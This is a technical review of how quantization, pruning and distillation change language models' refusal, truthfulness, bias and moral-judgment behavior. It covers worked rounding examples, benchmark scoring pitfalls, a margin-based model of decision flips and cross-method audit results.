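# Effects of quantization, pruning and distillation on the safety and value behaviors of language models

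## How language models are compressed and how their values are tested

A large language model predicts text using billions of learned numbers, called weights, that scale and combine the signals passing through its layers. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, which in 2022 required five or more large graphics processors for a single copy. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a trained model. Quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision, for example 4 bits instead of 16. Pruning uses a rule to select the least important parts of the model, then sets individual weights to zero or removes whole units or layers. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. A build is a compressed copy made with a particular method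 and settings, and a popular open model can circulate in a dozen or more builds.

Developers also train most chat models to follow norms, such as declining requests for help with serious harm, not repeating popular falsehoods, not relying on stereotypes, and judging clear moral cases sensibly. The standard compression methods don't take these norms into account. Their designers aimed to preserve text prediction and mostly tested for that. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) acknowledged this in the ethics statement of *GPTQ*, which introduced one of the most widely used quantization methods, and called for a thorough study of how compression affects secondary measures, particularly bias. Researchers have now done such studies, nearly all on open models with roughly 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (here, the same as weights), so the results apply to larger commercial systems only by inference.

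### Quantization

To store the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.18 and 0.04 in 4 bits each, a quantizer replaces each with a small whole number and keeps one shared scale, the step, that turns the whole numbers back into weights. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the step at N bits as the largest absolute value in the group divided by 2^(N−1) − 1. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, so the step here is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing each weight by 0.1 and rounding gives 7, −3, 2 and 0, and multiplying back gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.20 and 0. The errors are small, but the smallest weight has been rounded to zero.

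If an outlier of 2.80 replaces the 0.70, the step grows to 0.4. Of the three unchanged weights, −0.32 and 0.18 now have much larger rounding errors, and 0.04 still rounds to zero.

| Original weight | Integer at step 0.1 | Restored | Integer at step 0.4 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (then 2.80) | 7 | 0.70 | 7 | 2.80 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

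An outlier of 7.0 would increase the step to 1.0 and round all three weights to zero. The usual solution is to share each scale among fewer weights, so that an outlier increases the rounding error only in its own small group. Using fewer bits also makes the step larger. Under the standard approximation, the variance of the rounding error is the step squared divided by 12, so removing one bit roughly doubles the step and quadruples the variance.

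Round-to-nearest uses only the procedure just shown. GPTQ works layer by layer, choosing rounded weights to minimize the change in each layer's output on a sample of text called the calibration data. It rounds one column of weights at a time, then adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for part of the error. Frantar and colleagues calibrated on 128 passages of random web text. On OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, round-to-nearest at 4 bits raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text; lower is better) from 8.34 to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.37. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300, while GPTQ gave 8.68.

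*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about one percent of a model's weight channels matter far more than the rest, and that they can be found by looking for large incoming signals rather than large weights. On a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model at 3 bits, keeping that one percent in 16 bits cut perplexity from 23.54 to 11.39, while choosing the one percent by weight size left it at 22.37. Mixed precision is awkward for hardware, so AWQ multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. The two factors cancel, but the rounding error on those weights shrinks. The paper also argues that GPTQ can overfit its calibration text. This concern is relevant to refusal, because calibration text taken from random web pages presumably contains few examples of it.

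GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and its quantization schemes came more from a volunteer community than from papers. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the main ones. The older Q4_0 scheme gives each block of 32 weights a single scale. The newer "K" schemes group 256 weights into a super-block, split it into smaller parts and store scales for each part, often in quantized form. The number in a scheme's name only approximates the bits used per weight. Kurt's Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.1-8B is 69.4 percent smaller than the 16-bit file, which works out to about 4.9 bits per weight.

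All of these methods compress only the weights. Other methods also compress activations, the values a model computes as it runs. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means both are 8-bit. Activations are harder to round because they contain extreme outliers. Xiao and colleagues found a few channels with values around 100 times larger than most, which leave the other channels only two or three usable levels in an ordinary 8-bit scheme. SmoothQuant divides the outlier channels by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by it, which moves part of the difficulty to the weights, which are easier to round.

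The attention cache can also be quantized. While a model writes, it stores "keys" and "values" for every token (word or word fragment) it has already processed, and for long texts this cache can take up more memory than the weights. Weights are quantized once, after training, but the cache, as *Kitty* (2025) points out, has to be quantized while the model is running. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, tried several ways of grouping the cached numbers on Llama-2-13B, all at 2 bits, and scored each on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test described below. The original model scored 29.53. Using one scale per channel for keys and one per token for values gave 28.60, one per token for both gave 24.98, and one per channel for both gave 0.74. Bit-width alone is therefore a poor predictor of how a compressed model will behave.

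### Pruning

The oldest pruning rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. It worked well on small networks but does badly on language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that OPT-175B kept its accuracy only when magnitude pruning removed no more than 10 percent of the weights, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30 percent.

A small weight can still matter if its input is large. Suppose one weight of 0.1 receives inputs of typical size 100 and another of 0.5 receives inputs of size 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1, which contributes 10 to the output, and keeps the 0.5, which contributes 0.5. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Wanda, which scores each weight by its absolute size times the norm of its input over the calibration data, and removes the lowest scorers separately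 for each output unit. Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged, while SparseGPT adjusts them to compensate for those removed, using an approach similar to GPTQ's. With half its weights removed, LLaMA-7B averaged 46.9 percent on seven reasoning and language tasks after magnitude pruning, 54.2 after Wanda and 54.9 after SparseGPT, compared with 60.0 for the original model.

Those figures are for unstructured pruning, in which the zeros can fall anywhere. Hardware gains little from scattered zeros. A 2:4 pattern forces exactly two zeros into every four consecutive weights, which recent graphics processors can exploit. The constraint lowers accuracy, however, and LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda dropped further, to 48.5. Structured pruning removes entire rows, columns or layers and leaves a smaller ordinary model. It does the most damage per weight removed, so developers usually retrain the model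 afterwards. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a compressed Polish model, combines structured pruning with distillation.

The methods' practical gains differ more than their compression percentages do. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), which compares all three families of methods, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with half its weights zeroed by unstructured pruning still took up 14.96 gigabytes and ran about 2 percent faster than the original. The 2:4 version was the same size and about 70 percent faster. Quantization to 4 bits cut the file to 5.4 gigabytes. Anyone short of memory will therefore choose quantization first, so safety results for 4-bit models apply to far more real use than results for unstructured pruning do.

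### Distillation

At each position in a text a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Distillation in its classic form trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, usually by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over positions:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here v runs over the vocabulary, p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, and q(v) is the student's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that after a harmful request the teacher assigns probability 0.9 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.1 to one that begins an answer, while the student assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

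In the less resource-intensive form of distillation, developers have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as they would on human-written text. This text records which tokens the teacher produced but not how probable the alternatives were. Both forms train the student only on the prompts in the distillation set, so if that set contains no harmful requests, the objective does not directly reward refusing them.

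In distillation, the student can start as a separately trained model with its own behaviors or as a pruned copy of the teacher. Von Rad and colleagues counted only the second kind as compression. Their main example, Nvidia's Minitron, halves a Llama model and then trains the smaller model on the original's outputs. They estimated that this took 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster, compared with 41 seconds to prune the same model with Wanda. Because a distilled model has had so much further training, a change in its values could come from that training or from the lost capacity.

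### Tests of value-related behavior

Researchers test refusal by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests, such as those in HarmBench or AdvBench, and reporting the refusal rate, which is the share it declines. Jailbreak sets disguise the same kinds of request with role-play or odd encodings, or add strings of characters that an optimizer found to get past the model's refusals. Papers on jailbreaks often report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model does not decline.

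A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests. Over-refusal test sets detect this problem with harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The best known, XSTest, includes questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Refusal and over-refusal scores should be reported separately. The safety score of von Rad and colleagues averages jailbreak resistance, refusal of misuse and a measure of exaggerated caution, so if a model became stricter with all requests, its gains and losses on these components could cancel out and leave the score unchanged.

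TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer incorrectly, for instance about superstitions or medical myths. In the multiple-choice version known as MC2, the score is the probability the model gives to the true answers as a share of the probability it gives to all the listed answers. In the generation version, the model writes its own answer, and a program compares the text with reference answers or a judge rates it. Kurt's 54.79 for Llama-3.1-8B is an MC2 score, while the 29.53 that Liu and colleagues report for Llama-2-13B comes from generated text, so the two scores are not comparable.

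BBQ tests social bias with short stories about two people from different groups, followed by a question such as which of them was at fault. In the ambiguous version, the story lacks the information needed to answer, so the correct answer is that one cannot tell. A second version supplies the missing fact. StereoSet gives the model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless continuation, and measures which it rates as more likely. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped continuation to the anti-stereotyped one half the time, but so would a model that picks at random. StereoSet therefore also measures how often the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the meaningless one. Any bias score that improves under heavy compression should be reported with this second score, because the compressed model may only be choosing more randomly.

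In most moral judgment tests, the model chooses between given options. MoralChoice, for example, describes a situation and two possible actions. In its clear cases, one action breaks a widely accepted rule, and the score is how often the model picks the other. Its dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the useful measure is whether the compressed model makes the same choices as the original.

On every test, it is worth comparing the compressed model's decision on each prompt with the original's. A prompt on which the two decide differently is called a flip, and flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall rate. For example, if the compressed model answers five out of a hundred harmful requests that the original refused, and refuses five others that the original answered, its refusal rate is the same even though 10% of its decisions have changed.

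Free-text replies, unlike multiple-choice answers, have to be interpreted, and when there are thousands of them this is usually done by a program. The crudest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Another is to use a trained classifier that labels each reply as harmful or not. Increasingly, researchers use a stronger language model, with written instructions on what counts as harmful. Von Rad and colleagues used GPT-4o and a trained classifier for 12 of their 30 reliability tests, after checking both against human labels on 200 replies. The choice of method matters most for models so badly damaged by compression that they produce gibberish. A phrase search counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, while a harm classifier counts it as a safe reply because it contains nothing dangerous. The same broken model can therefore be scored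 as reckless or cautious, though neither score measures its values.

### Retention and the order of loss

Testing whether compression damages a model's values before its capabilities also requires measures of capability. Perplexity, the most common measure, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token of a reference text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. MMLU, an exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects from law to physics, is used as a proxy for general knowledge. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is used as a proxy for multi-step reasoning. Perplexity alone is a poor guide to scores on these tests. Three of Kurt's 5-bit builds had the same perplexity, 7.43, but scored 79.1, 78.5 and 75.7 on GSM8K.

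Scores on different scales become comparable as retention, the share of the original's score that a build keeps. Here guessing gets in the way. Suppose MMLU falls from 60 to 45 percent. Dividing gives a retention of 75 percent. But a model that knows nothing scores 25 on a four-option test, so the original had 35 points of real knowledge and the build has 20, which is 57 percent. The corrected formula is

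retention = (build's score − chance) / (original's score − chance)

The gap between raw retention and retention corrected for guessing widens as compression does more damage. In *LLMCBench*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) pruned half the weights of LLaMA3-8B with Wanda, and its MMLU score fell from 61.38 to 40.59, a raw retention of 66 percent and a corrected retention of 43 percent. Under the 2:4 pattern, the score fell to 27.57, which is 45 percent raw but only 7 percent corrected, because the model was scoring barely above chance. On QNLI, a two-option language test, the same model scored 50.86 before compression and 50.60 after, so its raw retention was above 99 percent even though both scores were close to chance.

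Yang and colleagues and von Rad and colleagues both report the raw ratio, which biases any comparison with refusal, because refusal has a floor at or near zero. A build that kept 60 percent of its refusals and 66 percent of its raw MMLU score would seem to have lost more of its refusal than its knowledge, although it had lost more knowledge. There is also reason for caution about the capability scores in *UNICOMP*. Its MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag scores for the original and pruned builds of Llama-3.1-8B match, to the second decimal, those that Yang and colleagues published for a different model, LLaMA3-8B. Its rows for 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ match Yang and colleagues' 8-bit rows. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to match this closely, and until someone explains the matches, those 4-bit rows are weak evidence of how much knowledge survives at 4 bits.

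To find which behavior degrades first, researchers can compress one model by one method to several levels, plot each behavior's retention against the amount of compression, and mark where each curve falls by a set share, such as 10 percent, and stays below that level. The behavior whose mark comes at the milder compression degrades first. Testing only one compressed version shows which behavior has lost more at that setting, but not which degraded first. The order has to be found separately for each method because measures such as 4-bit precision and 50 percent sparsity cannot be plotted on the same axis.

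Some of Kurt's figures for Llama-3.1-8B show how the definition works, and how easily it misleads.

| Build | Perplexity | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA (MC2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 7.32 | 77.63 | 63.50 | 54.79 |
| Q8_0 | 7.33 | 77.48 | 63.43 | 54.81 |
| Q4_K_M | 7.56 | 77.41 | 62.43 | 54.49 |
| Q4_0 | 7.74 | 75.66 | 62.20 | 52.68 |
| Q3_K_S | 8.96 | 68.31 | 59.31 | 54.08 |

GSM8K and chance-corrected MMLU scores both fall by more than 10 percent at the 3-bit build, to 88 and 89 percent of their original values. The raw TruthfulQA score never falls that far, so it appears more robust, but it has not been corrected for guessing. The chance level for its MC2 metric depends on how many of the listed answers are true. If that level averaged 40, the Q4_0 build would have kept only 86 percent of its above-chance score, and truthfulness would appear to fail at 4 bits, before knowledge.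 The smaller 3-bit build, however, would have kept 95 percent. A loss that reverses under stronger compression is more likely to be noise or a quirk of one format than the start of a decline, so the definition requires scores to stay below the threshold as compression increases.

Even when a behavior is clearly lost early as compression increases, the cause is uncertain. Compression may damage whatever produces the behavior, or the original model may just have had a small margin on many prompts, meaning that it was already close to the opposite decision.

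## What theory predicts compression will remove first

Four theories base the predicted order of loss on a property of the behavior: whether the calibration data cover it, how rare it is, how deeply training instilled it, or how simple it is. Their predictions conflict for refusal in particular. A fifth theory, the margin model, uses only how close each decision was before compression. Its predictions are the most precise and the most tested, though little of the testing involved refusal.

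### Four rival accounts

On the calibration account, methods such as GPTQ and Wanda protect only the behaviors that their calibration text triggers. Web text contains few refusals, so refusal should fade before general text prediction does. Adding harmful requests and refusals to the calibration text should preserve more refusal at the same number of bits, which repair experiments can test directly. Round-to-nearest offers another test because it uses no calibration data. It may do more damage overall, but it should not damage refusal disproportionately.

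The indirect evidence weighs against this account. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder 10,000 web documents became to predict after 3-bit or 4-bit quantization, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 50 pairs of quantization methods, the errors on individual documents had an average correlation of 0.82. One of the methods, NormalFloat, needs no calibration text because it sets its rounding levels from the bell-shaped distribution that weights usually follow. On a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, its errors still correlated at 0.78 to 0.90 with those of AWQ and GPTQ. Which documents suffer seems to depend more on the original model than on the calibration sample. But web documents resemble the calibration text, so the finding doesn't show what happens to a behavior that the text leaves out.

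An older account holds that compression harms performance on unusual cases first. It comes from work by Hooker and colleagues in 2019 and 2020 on pruned image classifiers. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, summarize the 2019 paper as showing that compressed networks behave differently from the originals on a narrow subset of examples, even when overall accuracy is the same. If this applies to language models, a compressed model would still refuse a plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions but make more mistakes with odd phrasings, uncommon languages, or stereotypes about small groups. The account would be wrong if performance fell as much on common cases as on rare ones.

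Chang and colleagues found larger losses on common cases than on rare ones. They called a document rare if the original Llama3-70B predicted it very poorly. At 3 bits, the negative log-probability per token of rare documents rose by an average of 0.14 with AWQ and 0.30 with GPTQ. Many of the easiest documents had large increases, averaging 0.67 with AWQ and 1.00 with GPTQ. On PopQA, a set of 14,000 factual questions graded by how well known their subjects are, a 3-bit Mistral model lost over 10 percent accuracy on moderately well-known subjects and lost the least on the most obscure and the most famous.

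Part of this may be a floor effect, since a model has little accuracy to lose on obscure subjects it already mostly got wrong. The underlying cause may also be the model's uncertainty rather than rarity. Khan and Tiwari cite a 2024 study by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit GPTQ disproportionately affected examples the original model was already unsure about. If models are often unsure about rare images, Hooker's result and Chang's could both be right.

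People who worry about compressed chat models usually assume that safety training is shallow. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites Qi and colleagues' (2025) finding that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Even at full precision, a model forced to begin with a compliant phrase often continues to comply. On this account, compression should remove refusal before knowledge and reasoning, which draw on far more of the model. The same prediction follows from a related argument that refusal is a weak signal among the model's activations.

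Even if a few opening tokens decide whether a model refuses, small changes to the weights won't necessarily alter those tokens. Depending on so few tokens could even help refusal survive. Suppose compression changes each important token with a probability of 1 percent, independently. A refusal that depends on three tokens then survives 97 percent of the time, while a mathematical solution that depends on 200 survives 13 percent of the time. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because a solution can recover from many changed tokens. But to predict that compression will remove refusal first, the shallow-safety account must also assume that the model only slightly prefers the opening tokens of a refusal to the alternatives. The account would be doubtful if refusal held steady while scores on multi-step reasoning fell, or if compressed models often refused more than their originals.

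The last account predicts that stability. A disposition such as declining to help with serious harm applies similarly across thousands of topics, so a model may need little capacity to represent it, whereas each fact has to be stored separately. Compression should then remove facts and skills first and broad dispositions late. To refute this, a study would have to show that a compression method reduced refusal while leaving knowledge, corrected for guessing, unchanged.

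*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer support. The researchers gave 106 models items from the World Values Survey, and they argue that information compression produces the models' values. They cite an estimate that a model can memorize about 3.64 bits of information per parameter. They reason that a model trained on far more text than it can memorize has to discard particulars and keep general regularities, including ways of weighing things that appear as values. They also say that larger models have more concentrated values.

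But this kind of compression happens during pretraining, when an optimizer adjusts every weight to predict text and can trade details for generalities. Quantization and pruning come afterwards and don't make that trade, since they are designed only to keep a finished model's outputs close to what they were. Zhang and colleagues compared models of different sizes and generations without quantizing or pruning any of them, so their findings concern scale. The link with scale is also doubtful. In their table, the answers of the ten open models, none above 14 billion parameters, have an average spread of 0.110, compared with 0.159 for the closed commercial models, so the smaller models' answers are more concentrated. Zhang and colleagues respond that the small models have different value profiles from one another and therefore lack a single stable core.

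### The margin model

All four accounts assume that compression treats kinds of behavior differently. The margin model starts from the assumption that it treats them alike. Let m be the original model's margin on a prompt. For refusal, m could be the log-probability of a refusing first token minus that of a complying one, so that a positive m means the model refuses. Compression changes the margin to

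m′ = m + ε

where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The decision flips when the noise is large enough, and in the right direction, to carry m′ across zero. The probability of this is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Only the ratio of margin to noise matters. With s = 0.5, a margin of 2 is four noise units from zero, and the decision flips about 0.003 percent of the time. A margin of 0.3 is only 0.6 units away, and the decision flips about 27 percent of the time.

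If the noise in the margin doubles with each bit removed, as the rounding step roughly does, the same two decisions fare as follows:

| Noise s | Margin of 2 | Margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 27% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 38% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% |

A behavior whose decisions all have wide margins appears unchanged for several compression steps and then deteriorates quickly, while one with many narrow-margin decisions starts to deteriorate at the mildest setting. The theoretical model therefore predicts that the order of loss depends on how many of a behavior's decisions have margins near zero, which can differ between two language models trained to the same norms. It also implies that the flip rate never exceeds 50 percent, because noise much larger than the margin makes the decision random.

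### Tests of the margin model

The most thorough test used reward models, which score replies and help developers train chat models or choose among candidate answers. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized reward models to 4 bits in several ways and had them choose the better of two replies. The margin is the difference between the two replies' scores. They measured s directly, as the standard deviation of the change in margins, rather than fitting it to the flips. In all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, between 88.9 and 100 percent of the flips occurred where the margin was within twice s of zero. The formula always predicted too many flips, typically 20 to 45 percent more than occurred.

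The formula did worse on judge models, which are ordinary chat models asked to name the better reply. Their margin is the difference between the raw scores for answering "A" and "B". In two of six settings, the formula predicted too few flips. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model under round-to-nearest, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6 percent, but the actual rate was 37.6 percent. Many of those flips had margins three to five noise units from zero, where a normal distribution allows almost none. This exception matters for refusal because refusal also depends on a chat model's token probabilities rather than a single trained score.

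The ranking of decisions by margin held up best. In held-out tests by Shewale and colleagues, a randomly chosen flipped decision had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 93 percent of the time. Any formula that decreases with the margin gives the same ranking, so this result supports the importance of margins but not the bell curve. The paper also found that larger models make fewer decisions with small margins. In one family, the share of decisions within two noise units of zero fell from 24.9 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0 percent at 8 billion. If refusal behaves similarly, results from the small models that dominate this research overstate the danger for large ones.

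The bell curve itself fits well in a different setting. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested two models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, with both weights and activations at 4 bits. On 400 school mathematics problems, 47 and 51 percent of the near-tied token choices flipped, close to the 50 percent that the curve predicts. Across all margins, the curve missed the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points on one model and 0.8 on the other, although the researchers had fitted s to the flips.

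Felicio (2026), *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined whether one description covers unrelated compression methods. The study compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies and measured how often the most probable next token changed, or flipped, when original and copy were given the same text. The flip rate closely followed total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. Total variation is 0.3 in the earlier distillation example, where the teacher's probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 and the student's were 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95 percent of the copies. So if the total variation between a copy and its original averages 0.10, about a tenth of the copy's most probable next tokens will have changed.

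Flips grow roughly as the square root of KL divergence, because a small disturbance changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size but changes KL in proportion to the square of its size. For a given model and set of texts, rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, three pruning methods, attention-cache quantization, layer removal and plain random noise all fell within about 5.5 percent of a single such curve, and only layer removal deviated significantly. Where the two leading tokens were nearly tied, compression pushed the gap toward a flip about half the time, as noise with a mean of zero should. The agreement also held when the calibration text changed, which is further evidence against the calibration account.

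These results concern how many tokens change, and Felicio notes that the same number of changes can do different amounts of harm. The texts were encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and exam questions. Two methods could change the same number of tokens on these texts and still differ on refusal, which depends on the first few tokens of a response.

There is only a little evidence on refusal itself. Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared real 4-bit rounding error with random weight noise by looking at margins on the first token of the reply. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model, as the margin model predicts. But real quantization caused more flips than the noise did, so the noise did not reproduce the full effect of quantization.

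One possibility is that compression also moves margins systematically. Kaya summarizes a study of sixteen models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, as finding that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and that it affects different kinds of decision to different degrees. Khan and Tiwari tested the idea on a 421-million-parameter model that picks among named options. Small margins again identified most of the flipped decisions, but the margins had shifted by a constant amount and had not shrunk. A formula that allows for both is

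m′ = a·m + b + ε

where a below 1 shrinks every margin and b shifts them all the same way. Shrinkage alone flips nothing, because 60 percent of a positive margin is still positive. It does its harm by bringing decisions within reach of the noise. A shift works differently, since it favors one decision over the other. The chances below are an illustration, with s = 0.5 and margins one unit from zero on either side.

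| Effect of compression | Refused prompt flips (m = 1) | Answered prompt flips (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Margins shrink to 60%, plus noise | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Margins shift by −0.5, plus noise | 15.9% | 0.1% |

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested refusal on 320 harmful prompts from HarmBench, and its results suggest that shifts do occur. With its attention cache at 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B complied with 12 percent of the prompts it had originally refused, yet its overall refusal rate rose from 65.3 to 76.6 percent. This means that about 61 of the 111 prompts it had originally answered became refusals. That is 55 percent, while noise with a mean of zero should flip at most half. Either something pushed the model toward refusing, or the scoring counted some damaged replies as refusals. Gemma-2-9B lost only 2.6 percent of its original refusals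 at 3 bits but 91.8 percent at 2 bits. The late, sudden drop resembles what wide margins would produce, but it is again far larger than zero-mean noise can explain. The noise model therefore describes mild compression, and 2-bit results need some other explanation.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of vocabulary in small quantized models, points out that existing margin results come from ranking answer options supplied by the researchers. Free-text refusals are not chosen from such a list. A reply can open with an apology and then comply, and a margin measured on its first token would miss the compliance.

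### Flips behind an unchanged score

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure called flips, which counts the answers that change when a language model is compressed. They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit original on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. One scheme caused almost no flips, but others changed up to 13.6 percent of answers, even where accuracy was similar. Removing layers or pruning weights with Wanda also increased flips while accuracy on MMLU held steady.

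Shewale and colleagues give the clearest example of individual decisions changing while the overall score barely moves. Their 1-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.41 percent before 4-bit quantization and 88.38 percent after, but 119 of its 2,985 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Refusal can show the same pattern. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell only from 51.9 to 49.7 percent when its attention cache was quantized to 4 bits, a net loss of 7 refusals in 320 prompts. But the model began complying with 22 prompts it used to refuse, which matters more than the net change to someone worried about a particular harmful request. The net loss of 7 implies that it also began refusing about 15 prompts it used to answer.

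Some flips have causes other than compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found that restarting the program that runs a model could change up to 22 of roughly 2,400 decisions. The 4-bit builds they tested changed more decisions than any restart or switch of software did, by at least 5 percentage points. A flip rate of 1 percent might therefore come from the software, but a rate of 10 percent is hard to explain that way.

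### The ceiling effect

Random flips lower a high score more than a middling one. Suppose compression flips 5 percent of all decisions, regardless of margin. A model that refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests loses 4.75 refusals on average and gains 0.25 from the 5 requests it didn't refuse, so its refusal rate falls by 4.5 points. A model that answers 60 of 100 four-choice questions correctly loses 3 correct answers. Two of its 40 wrong answers also change, and a third of those changes land on the correct option, so it gains back about 0.7 and its score falls by about 2.3 points.

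| Measure | Before | After | Change in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 95 | 90.5 | −4.5 | 95% |
| Four-choice exam | 60 | 57.7 | −2.3 | 93% (corrected for guessing) |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 5 | 9.5 | +4.5 | – |

Refusal has fallen by almost twice as many points, although the flips hit both tests equally. A larger fall in refusal therefore does not by itself show that refusal is more fragile. Converting to retention doesn't solve the problem, because the exam then appears to have lost slightly more when refusal is measured from a floor of zero and the exam from a chance level of 25.

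Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, helps distinguish random flips from a general weakening of refusal. Random flips make the model refuse some harmless requests it would have answered, which raises the refusal rate on those requests from 5 to 9.5 percent, while it also refuses fewer harmful ones. If compression had weakened refusal generally, both rates would fall.

Unlike in the illustration, real flips are concentrated among close calls. The smallest reward model in Shewale and colleagues made 2,613 correct decisions and 372 wrong ones before 4-bit rounding. Rounding flipped about 10 percent of the correct decisions and 30 percent of the wrong ones, presumably because the wrong ones had smaller margins. Accuracy still fell by 5 points because there were seven times as many correct decisions as wrong ones. To show that refusal is more fragile, a study would have to compare refusals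 with exam answers whose margins, relative to the noise, were similar before compression.

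## Audits that compare quantization, pruning and distillation on the same models

Several research groups have compressed the same few models by different methods and run a wide range of tests on every version. These audits give the best evidence on which methods preserve value-related behavior overall. They give weaker evidence on the order in which behaviors are lost, because most try each method at only one or two settings. They also average dozens of tests into a few scores, which can hide large changes.

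### The first broad audit

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, compressed three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, a chat model based on the first Llama. They pruned each model in the 2:4 pattern with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda, and quantized it with GPTQ and AWQ. They then tested the models with DecodingTrust, which gives a score from 0 to 100 on each of eight dimensions. Five are stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. The other three are robustness to text altered by an attacker, to unfamiliar kinds of text, and to misleading examples in the prompt. They measured capability with MMLU.

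8-bit quantization and 2:4 pruning both nominally halve a model's size, so comparing them is fair. The 8-bit builds lost less than 3 points on every measure, while the pruned builds lost more than 5 points on at least three dimensions. At 4 bits, which Hong and colleagues studied mainly on the Llama 2 chat model, no measure fell by more than 5 points. The base Llama 2, which had no safety training, kept its scores at 8 bits about as well as the chat models did. 8-bit quantization therefore seems to preserve a model's behavior, good or bad.

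At 3 bits the two quantization methods diverged. With AWQ, the chat model lost only about 3 points on MMLU and at most 5 on six of the eight dimensions, but about 10 on fairness. With GPTQ, it lost about 8 points on MMLU, 30 on unfamiliar text and 50 on toxicity. The toxicity test included an instruction not to write anything toxic. The less compressed versions responded to between 10 and 60 percent of the prompts, while the 3-bit GPTQ build responded to 80 percent. On unfamiliar text, the same build wrote "neg" where the instructions asked for "negative", or wrote nothing. Hong and colleagues suspect that both failures occurred because the model became worse at following instructions, and in a separate test 3-bit GPTQ followed instructions much worse than 3-bit AWQ. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of only two builds can't establish the cause.

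Some scores improved with quantization. The chat model's ethics score, which measures how well it recognizes immoral actions, rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with 4-bit GPTQ and to 62.8 with 4-bit AWQ. When the researchers added a sentence meant to mislead the model, the 4-bit GPTQ version missed fewer immoral actions than the original. In the other ethics tests, it mainly declined fewer questions. The gain did not appear at 8 or 3 bits, and much of it seems to reflect a greater willingness to answer, although Hong and colleagues suggest that moderate quantization brings out hidden abilities.

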